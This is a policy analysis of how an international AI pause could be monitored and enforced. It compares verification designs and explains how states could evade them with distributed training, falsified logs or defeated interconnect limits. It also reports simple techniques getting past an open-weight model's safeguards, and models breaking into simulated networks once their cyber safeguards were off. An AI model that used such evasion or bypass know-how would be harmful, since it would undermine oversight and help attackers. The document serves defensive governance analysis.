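Half a million H100-equivalents at one site would need as much electricity as a small city, so a government hiding that many would probably want to spread them out. Distributed training makes this possible, but it is less efficient than training at one site because chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly.

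In the most common training setup, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each group calculates how the model's parameters should change to reduce its error. The groups then average their changes, apply the result to every copy, and begin the next step. Inside a data centre, fast cables make this exchange quick enough that the chips spend most of their time computing.

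Over slow links, chips would spend more time exchanging updates than computing them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the update to each takes two bytes, so a full set of updates is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it would take nearly 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second link and 44 hours over a 100-megabit home connection. If the run had a million steps, 100,000 H100s would need about seven seconds to compute each one. With an 11-minute exchange after every step, the run would take 20 years instead of three months.

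Researchers reduce the delay by having the sites compress their changes or exchange them less often. With fewer exchanges, each copy trains longer on its own share of the data, and the copies drift apart. The average of their changes is then a less accurate estimate of how the model should change, so the run needs more computation to reach the same quality. Memory is another constraint. Each site has to hold the model, or its share of it, along with the working data for training. A site with little memory can train only a small model unless it passes pieces of the work to other sites over the same slow links.

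The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used proper AI chips in different places. This is good evidence that nobody can yet train a frontier model this way without a serious effort, but weaker evidence about what a government could do, because developers who can afford a frontier run have had strong reasons to put their chips in one place. A government with a few dozen hidden clusters, each with thousands of chips and good cables between them, would also have a much easier task than someone linking thousands of tiny sites over the internet.

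Ordinary computers are a smaller concern. The same post reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could enlist that many in secret. According to the post, the concern would grow if production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The post suggests that governments could then cap the number of devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

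### The gap in MIRI's definition

MIRI's draft agreement sets a low threshold of 16 H100s, or 15,840 trillion operations a second, partly to prevent distributed training. The draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the connections inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home or office connection, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

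Distributed training was already illegal under the draft, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the rule would have been hard to enforce. Each site in a scattered network could stay below the threshold, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. The drafters knew of this possibility, but developers generally considered ordinary internet connections too slow for serious training.

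To check this, a MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator. It extrapolates from how training quality changed with scale in those experiments to predict how good a model a much larger network could train, given different arrangements of sites. The results led MIRI to add a second limit in April 2026, which requires owners to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the total in 16 H100s.

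The memory limit works because chips differ in how much memory they carry for a given speed. Under a limit on computing power alone, a site could hold a lot of memory and so train a larger model. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and training needs working space on top of that. According to the simulator, adding the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many sites.

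A government that wanted a frontier model badly enough would probably pay double, but the number of sites is a greater obstacle. In groups of 16, 100,000 H100s would occupy 6,250 sites and 500,000 would occupy about 31,000, which fits MIRI's description of "tens of thousands" of sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain each one. If each of the 31,000 sites had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure in a year, because a technician talked or a neighbour became curious, inspectors would have a 95% chance of learning about at least one.

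Inspectors who learn about one site would still have to find the rest of the network. A site below both limits needs no registration, so they would also have to show that it was working with others. MIRI expects that challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects, might turn up evidence that leads from one site to the rest. MIRI thinks these inspections, an initial search that locates most existing chips, and protection for whistleblowers would together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a network secret.

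That conclusion is plausible for tens of thousands of tiny sites. The simulator's numbers are less certain, because they extrapolate from small experiments. The largest decentralised run is 0.1% of frontier scale, so predictions about a frontier model require extrapolating about a thousandfold. Slow links could hurt more at that scale than in the experiments. Better methods could also make them hurt less, and the network would then need fewer sites.

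The revised definition also would not stop a government that ignores it. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips is already far above the limit of 16, and the difficulty is finding it. Even for small sites, a fixed limit weakens with time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year for five years, 16 H100s could do what nearly 3,900 could do at signing. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, they could do what about 120 could. Alexander expects that once someone can train a dangerous system on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could hold, because anyone might be hiding a few such machines.

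## Monitoring regimes proposed for a pause, tested against the standard

As long as a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips, monitors can find and count them. Five detailed designs try to build a monitoring regime on this. MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A are complete deals, with limits on development and ways to enforce them, while the other three focus on how each side would check the other. To prevent catastrophe on its own, any of them would have to satisfy the inequality set out earlier, that detection and response together take less time than breakout.

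### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. This limit is well below today's frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the trillion-parameter run described earlier would be 300 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

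The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities fits these thresholds. Running at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need nearly five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, so a small owner would be unlikely to break the ban by accident or in a hurry. However, they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about 18 days, and nobody would be there to check whether the owner had asked for it.

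The United States and China would lead the council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each country would also do its own monitoring of the other. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips so they could establish whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones. The draft allows medium-sized training runs, and inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. The draft separately bans research into more capable AI. That ban would be hard to police directly, but an unfamiliar method in a training run would suggest that somebody had broken it.

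A breach at a monitored facility would probably be detected within days. Finding a secret site would take longer, because it would depend on someone noticing a gap in sales records or an unusual electricity load, or on an informant coming forward. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues needs no new devices at the start, but governments would have to find most of the world's chips before it offered much protection. They suggest phasing it in, starting with transparency measures. In late 2025 they thought the full agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it.

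A government could also break the agreement openly. The monitored facilities would still be full of working chips, and a country that expelled the inspectors from a site as powerful as Colossus 2 could finish the trillion-parameter run in about eight days. Other governments would know at once, but negotiations and sanctions take far longer. The resulting model might be no better than today's best, but the same chips could then train the next one.

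Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips so people can still use existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state. That seems reasonable for a country with one or two large data centres, but it is much less convincing for the United States or China, which hold most of the chips and would also be the main enforcers.

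### Plan A

*Introducing Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and send them all to "whitesites", data centres that each side can audit. Auditors from both countries would work in the chip factories and check that shipments went only to licensed customers. At the whitesites, monitoring devices would show each government what the other's chips were doing, and auditors would confirm that nobody had removed or altered the devices.

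Forbidden work at a whitesite should show up in the devices' data, and a diverted shipment as a mismatch between what a factory made and what the whitesites received. The sites would also have network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. These precautions would help the monitors too, because a stolen model would shorten the breakout time.

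*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the devices would take one to two years to prepare. If governments signed a deal before the devices were ready, they would have to keep the chips off or rely on inspectors.

Chips that the initial search missed could be used to evade the plan, but politics may be a bigger obstacle. Chinese auditors would need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, and American auditors would need the same access to SMIC's factories in China. Alexander describes chipmaking places outside the US and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats some countries as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors".

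Friedman also cites the plan's own estimate that the deal would have roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously damaged within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. The precedents are discouraging. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years by Alexander's count. Plan A aims to limit this risk by finishing its alignment work within a decade or two. A pause alone would run the same risk every year, with no date at which it could safely end.

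### Whole-lab inspection

A simpler idea is for the United States and China to place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Choussat and Khoja propose this "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Inspectors would have physical access to the hardware and read-only access to code, work logs, staff messages and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information. According to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data.

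Inspectors would begin with the jobs that used the most compute and ask staff what each job was for. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, and compare a model's abilities before and after each round of training. They might detect a breach by finding a large job that nobody could explain, or an engineer whose answers did not match the logs. Governments could begin whenever they chose, because the inspections would require no new inventions. Choussat and Khoja think such inspections alone could support many years of delay.

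The logs are a weak point because the inspected company makes them. Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors to the American and Russian ones who counted warheads by hand on each other's military bases, but a warhead is a physical object that inspectors can count directly. A company acting on its government's orders could run forbidden jobs on machines that record nothing, or label them as customer traffic. To catch this, inspectors would need to measure independently how much work the chips had done and check that the logged jobs added up to it.

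*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such accounts might work in a slowdown. Companies would log every job with its chip-hours, user and data. Every two weeks or so they would publish how much of their compute had gone into making AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic method is not robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They also conclude that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

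If that means 6% of total compute, a company with as much compute as Colossus 2 could misreport roughly 66,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the trillion-parameter run in just over four months. An error of that size may be tolerable in a slowdown, but it is much too large for a pause.

Inspectors in company offices would also miss a military laboratory elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find one, but these have the limits described earlier.

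Governments might object most to the loss of secrecy. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument is better for China than for the United States, because the United States would be giving away what China now has to steal. The ease of theft also weakens the case for relying on inspections, because a covert project could steal a model too, leaving monitors much less time to detect it.

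### The Oxford report's verification hardware

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, take secrecy much more seriously. Their report, which came out of the University of Oxford in July 2025, looks for methods that would still work under four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.
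- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

If training works well across scattered sites and algorithms improve quickly, monitors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If some of the computing is secret military work, governments will not let a rival's inspectors read the logs.

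The scheme would need purpose-built devices in each data centre to record evidence of what the chips did, and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. Software there would examine the confidential evidence and release only the result both sides had agreed to share. China might learn that an American training run had stayed below the limit without learning anything else about the model. A breach would show up if the evidence failed the check, or if the data centre's owner could not or would not provide it.

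This design would protect secrets better than inspectors could and would be hard for a state to fool, but nobody can use it yet. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons.

The devices also provide no information about undeclared sites. The report's first assumption makes this gap more serious, because if scattered training loses little efficiency, hidden chips are more useful than they would be with today's methods. Harack and colleagues doubt that states can reliably learn the details of each other's computing without cooperation, so the scheme needs some other way to find undeclared sites.

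### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper also dates from July 2025, propose six layers of verification that combine devices with people. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, namely network taps that copy the data passing between chips and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. They think any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six at once.

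A breach could therefore come to light if a chip logged work that its owner had not declared, a sensor showed more power use than the declared work could explain, or an engineer contradicted a colleague. Features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but governments might have to replace insecure chips to get it. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to existing chips, although the sensors would probably need separate, trusted computers to analyse their readings.

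Finding undeclared chips would require a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who holds each chip from manufacture to destruction. This would extend the chip tracking described earlier to a chip's whole life, but it would still miss chips that disappeared before the record began. A government could also report working chips as broken and keep them, so inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed.

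Baker and colleagues warn that until engineers make substantial progress, cheats could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors, which make up three of the six layers. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, which are easier to set up because they have precedents and need no new technology, but they work much less well against a small, loyal and isolated staff. A pause that began now would therefore have much less redundancy than six reliable layers would provide.

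### Whether the devices have to come first

Some people think a verifiable pause has to wait for better devices. They argue that governments would refuse checks that exposed trade secrets, and that a hostile state could defeat today's privacy-preserving devices, for instance by extracting a chip's secret key or flipping bits with a laser. Choussat and Khoja reply that human inspectors need none of this technology, and that only political will is missing.

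The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The draft treaty accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a way to begin a pause without mature devices. Under its Article VII, inspectors would probably have to monitor chips on site continuously, or owners would have to switch them off until the technology matured. David (in Somerville) also expects a shutdown at first, and says verification tools would let data centres turn back on. Better devices would therefore mainly increase how much computing a pause could allow.

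Switched-off chips are much harder to misuse secretly, and checking that they are off reveals little confidential information. But people would lose the services that ran on those chips, and a government could switch them on again. To lengthen breakout from days to months, inspectors would also have to remove parts that take months to replace.

Monitoring busy data centres by hand would be cheaper for users but far less reliable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that monitors would screen millions of workloads a day, even if they checked only a small sample. Choussat and Khoja propose that AI agents read the records and pass suspicious cases to the inspectors. Those agents would have to be honest and hard to fool, but nobody can yet guarantee either, which is one reason for pausing AI development.

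IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing would be worthwhile whoever is right about inspectors, because it would shorten the period in which governments had to choose between keeping data centres idle and accepting weak checks.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

The hardest technical problem is to show a rival what a data centre is doing without revealing the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network cables that copy what enters and leaves the servers and calculate a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The other country receives only the hashes. It later picks some at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into an isolated computer, which repeats the work and reports only whether the owner described it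 truthfully. Neither country has to trust chips that the other made.

Random checks work very well against a large violation, because the chance of detection grows with the number of jobs, as it does with the number of years. Checking one job in 10,000 gives a 95% chance of catching a cheat who runs 30,000 forbidden jobs. If the taps recorded every step, a training run with a million steps would leave at least a million records and would almost certainly be caught.

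Making sure the taps cover everything is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a way to collect evidence from all the data moving in and out of a cluster, but it does not address undeclared chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several open questions, including whether the light in a fibre-optic cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. The system overview, also by Cankaya, sets demanding targets for the equipment, which should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to deploy.

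#### Limiting the network

A cruder method limits how fast servers can send data to each other. This would obstruct training but not inference, because servers that run separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this with four Nvidia chips in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text queries sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images reached 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second would have allowed all the inference tested, apart from the initial loading of the model.

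They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges updates much less often, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were easy to distinguish from inference.

For a larger model, the limit would slow training severely even with DiLoCo. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so a full set of updates at two bytes each is about 1.34 terabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take 15.5 days. If each step took 10 seconds, 500 steps would take 83 minutes, and waiting for the network would make the run about 270 times slower. If researchers learned to compress the updates a hundredfold without losing quality, sending them would take less than four hours and the run would be less than four times slower. Better ways to train over slow links could therefore remove most of the limit's effect.

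Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe other ways to defeat it. The measurements in their version are trivial to fake because the owner's computers take them. Reinforcement learning might also go undetected, since it is mostly inference with only a small amount of conventional training. That is a serious gap if a covert developer already has a strong model and wants to improve it.

#### Wiping memory and measuring current

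A data centre could also hide a half-trained model in its memory. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to erase one without trusting the machine's owner. The inspector makes the machine fill its memory with numbers calculated from a seed, then asks for the contents of random locations. The machine has about a thousandth of a second to answer, which is too little time to recalculate the numbers. If it answers correctly every time, it must have stored them, leaving almost no room for anything else.

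The engineers ran the method on a small Raspberry Pi computer and on Nvidia's H200 chips. From those results they estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well would bring the total to around 24 hours, because disks become much slower once their fast cache is full. A weekly wipe would use about 0.4% of computing time without the disks and 14% with them. Amodo Design plans to investigate whether data centres could avoid the delay by keeping disks away from the chips.

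Other researchers measure electricity instead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a November test that compares the current a chip draws with a reference recording of the work its owner declared. If someone has corrupted the recording, the check can fail undetected.

Parts of a verification system exist, but engineers have mostly tested them on a few chips, and not against a hostile state. *Introducing Plan A* sets a schedule of one to two years, in which engineers would have to finish the parts, mass-produce them and let skilled attackers try to break them. Harack and colleagues allow five years, which is a safer assumption for a system with no backup.

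### Stopping a violator

Once monitors find a violation, someone has to stop it. Scher and colleagues propose trying diplomacy, visa bans, sanctions and supply controls first, with disruption as the last resort.

Cutting off chips works best before a country has enough of them. After that, the country can't add or replace chips, but its existing ones keep running. A supply cut might stop a small covert project that needed 13 years to catch up, because many of its chips would fail before then. It would make almost no difference to a government that had expelled the inspectors from a site like Colossus 2 and needed only eight days.

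Choussat and Khoja suggest quicker measures against a country that refuses inspections or ends them. Its rivals could sabotage important suppliers, plant hidden flaws in its training data, or attack its chips with something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet reached machines not connected to the internet, but its makers prepared for a long time and knew which site to target. Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it, so attackers would have to keep finding new ways in.

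#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to strikes on data centres. If every government expected these attacks, none would have much reason to make such a bid. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers will not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

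This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, and it might restrain a country that refuses all inspections. But it needs good intelligence, because a government cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The decision to act is also harder than in nuclear deterrence, where retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. A government that bombed a data centre would be striking first, based on its own judgement of what the chips were being used for.

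Bombing a site because of a false alarm could start a war. In the earlier example of a search for hidden sites, about 27% of the alarms that passed two independent checks were real, compared with 87% of those that passed three. Suppose that bombing a real covert project removes a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that bombing any site in a nuclear-armed country creates a 3% risk of nuclear war. After two checks, a strike would on average remove a 2.7% risk of AI catastrophe and create a 3% risk of nuclear war. After three, it would remove an 8.7% risk and create the same 3% risk. These risks are invented, but the value of a real strike would depend on the quality of the monitoring in the same way.

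Plan A includes a similar threat, called "mutually assured compute destruction". Data centres would be deliberately vulnerable, so each side could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. This would help if inspectors were expelled, because a missile could reach a known site well within eight days.

Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis less stable. A government whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike is able to wait, but exposed data centres might tempt governments to seize or sabotage them early, destroy them in a false alarm, or use them before losing them. He is more hopeful about modest cooperation, such as advance notifications, managed access to declared civilian sites, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities, and crisis hotlines. These measures would probably reduce the risk of war, but they would not stop a government that had already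 decided to break out.

### How the five designs compare

None of the designs would be robust enough today to serve as the only barrier to catastrophe. Whole-lab inspection is the quickest to set up, but it is also the easiest for a state to cheat and exposes the most secrets. The Oxford hardware would be much harder to cheat and would expose far fewer secrets, but it needs years of work. Governments would probably do best to combine the designs. They could start with resident inspectors and switched-off chips, then allow more computing as the hardware passed its tests. Hidden chips would remain a weakness throughout.

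In the table, "good" means a design would probably be adequate on that point if it were the only safeguard, "fair" means it would need luck or more work, and "poor" means it would probably fail. The scores are judgements based on the evidence above and leave out enforcement, which would be difficult under any of the designs.

| Design | Coverage | Timeliness | Resistance to a cheating state | Secrecy | Readiness |
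|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Fair: covers research and all groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but some chips would stay hidden | Fair: inspectors are on site, but an open breakout could take days | Fair: strongest while chips are off | Fair: idle chips reveal little, busy ones much more | Fair: inspectors could start soon, but finding the chips would take longer |
| Plan A | Fair: expects to find 98.5% of chips | Fair: small hidden projects may need years, but an open breakout could take days | Fair: depends on untested devices and a lasting deal | Fair: each side sees much of the other's AI work | Fair: one to two years by its supporters' estimate |
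| Whole-lab inspection | Poor: sees little outside the inspected companies | Fair: quick inside those companies, slow elsewhere | Poor: the company makes the logs | Poor: rivals can read code and messages | Good: needs no new technology |
| Oxford verification hardware | Poor: needs another way to find undeclared chips | Fair: could be quick at declared sites once installed | Good at declared sites, if engineers can build it | Good: releases only agreed answers | Poor: up to five years of serious effort |
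| Six layers | Fair: custody records and informants could reveal hidden sites | Poor today: nobody knows when an informant will speak | Poor today, good if all six layers work | Fair: devices could protect data, but interviews and spying may expose it | Fair: staff-based layers could start soon, devices later |

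## Dangers that remain when every large site is watched

A pause could fail to prevent a catastrophe even if monitors overcame these weaknesses, so that they knew of every data centre large enough for a frontier training run, could tell what its chips were computing, and detected every violation there. People would still have existing models, and better methods would let them do more with whatever computing the rules allowed. The agreement might also end before anyone had learned to build advanced AI safely, and development could then advance rapidly.

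### Models that people already have

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

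Hacking is one of the easier dangerous abilities to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into its hardest range in every completed run. AISI had not planted any route for them to find. Eight months earlier, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

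Open-weight models cannot yet do this, but they are not far behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model matched a closed model from June on three new ranges, although neither could complete the hardest one.

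Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. In a more practical test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

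Watching large data centres would do nothing about copies of AI models on small machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from MIRI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy it had of a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove this to a rival.

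Owners could also modify the models. MIRI's draft agreement requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. If that limit counted only the new training, someone with an open-weight model that uses 50 billion parameters per token could train it on another 33 billion tokens, the equivalent of about 250,000 long books. That is plenty to remove safeguards or teach a specialised skill, though probably not enough to produce a much more capable general system.

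The best reply is that nobody has caused a catastrophe with today's models, and a pause would stop people from building models that might cause one. For this reason, Barnett would allow people to keep running existing systems. A few chips can also run only a few copies at once, so anyone who wanted thousands of AI agents working together would need a large site, which monitors would be watching. A pause would also give defenders longer to prepare. As Fasano and colleagues describe, Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. At present, defenders get a few months' head start before attackers can download something comparable. If a pause also stopped open-weight developers, defenders could keep that head start for years.

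This reply is fairly strong if the pause begins now and sets a low ceiling. If the ceiling were set at today's frontier, open-weight developers could legally catch up, and if the present lag holds, by the middle of 2027 anyone might be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. Small groups of chips would also become more useful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, with better methods alone accounting for about a threefold fall. If methods kept improving at that rate for three years, a machine that runs one agent today could run 27 equally capable ones.

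Today's models may also be unsafe by Barnett's definition, which counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another model that could directly cause a catastrophe. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so existing models may already meet that definition or be close to it. Monitors can enforce a low ceiling and watch for misuse in large data centres, but they cannot protect anyone from the copies that people have already downloaded. That protection requires better defences against what those copies can do.

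### A fixed limit that permits more every year

A ceiling fixed in FLOP permits more capable models as methods improve, but estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that found the compute needed for the same performance falls roughly two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 60-fold fall, which would halve the compute needed about every two months.

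The difference matters a great deal for the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. The table shows how large a run at signing would be equivalent to a permitted run two years later, and how long before a permitted run could match the trillion-parameter run described earlier, which needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent of a permitted run after two years | Time to match the trillion-parameter run |
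|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.2 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 years |

At the tenfold rate, developers could legally train a model of roughly today's frontier scale in the third year of the pause, so even perfect monitoring would detect no violation.

The highest estimate probably applies only up to the pre-pause frontier. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI identified the models that had reached it with record low compute and measured how fast the compute needed fell. This measures how quickly followers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, and followers can learn from the leader's model. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. During a pause, this help would run out once followers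 reached the pre-pause frontier.

A pause might also slow progress in methods, because some of it depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from companies increasing their compute, by about 4.1 times a year for notable models, rather than from steady new inventions. A few inventions save more compute the larger the run. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A compute ceiling would prevent developers from gaining any more of these savings. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

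These are good reasons to expect a pause to slow progress, but not to stop it. The experiments went up to only 10^18 FLOP, and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations. Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most software progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers could continue this work during a pause, since existing models can write new training data.

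Governments could lower the compute limit to compensate, but this would work only for a short time. If they cut it threefold every year from 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 4 × 10^21 after five years, below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any approval today. Monitors would have to cover smaller and smaller sites, and Barnett expects controls on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model. Preventing that would require slowing research, since better monitoring could only delay it.

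### Restricting research

MIRI's draft agreement would slow research by banning work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or endangers verification, but it would still allow work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary, partly because methods improve steadily and sometimes improve suddenly with little warning. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning, the neural-network method behind current models, might need so little compute that limits on chips would be irrelevant.

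To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. A government that recruited many of the best into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their disappearance.

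Ideas are much harder to police than chips. A researcher can develop an idea on paper or a small computer and tell thousands of people about it in an afternoon, and nobody can confiscate it. It is also hard to prove that no research is happening. Barnett points out that governments unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes, even ones unrelated to AI. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to take part. And if AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human experts would achieve much less.

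Officials would also have to recognise forbidden ideas. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method has also made the model smarter, but benchmarks do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, so by the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small change, and the companies scale it up. The reader thought that such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects.

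The critic who wanted secrecy rules feared the discovery of a far more efficient learning method, and thinks Plan A does too little to prevent it. This critic would also have governments dissolve the AI laboratories if they had the will. Someone replied that the criticism was overstated because the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. But according to another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the plan's authors has since agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulation and that publishing all research would not be enough. A third reader worried that people could use the published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

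The critic is right about a pause with no other safeguard. Plan A can control which methods companies use in monitored data centres, but a method that worked on modest hardware could be used elsewhere. MIRI's ban covers this danger better, though it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

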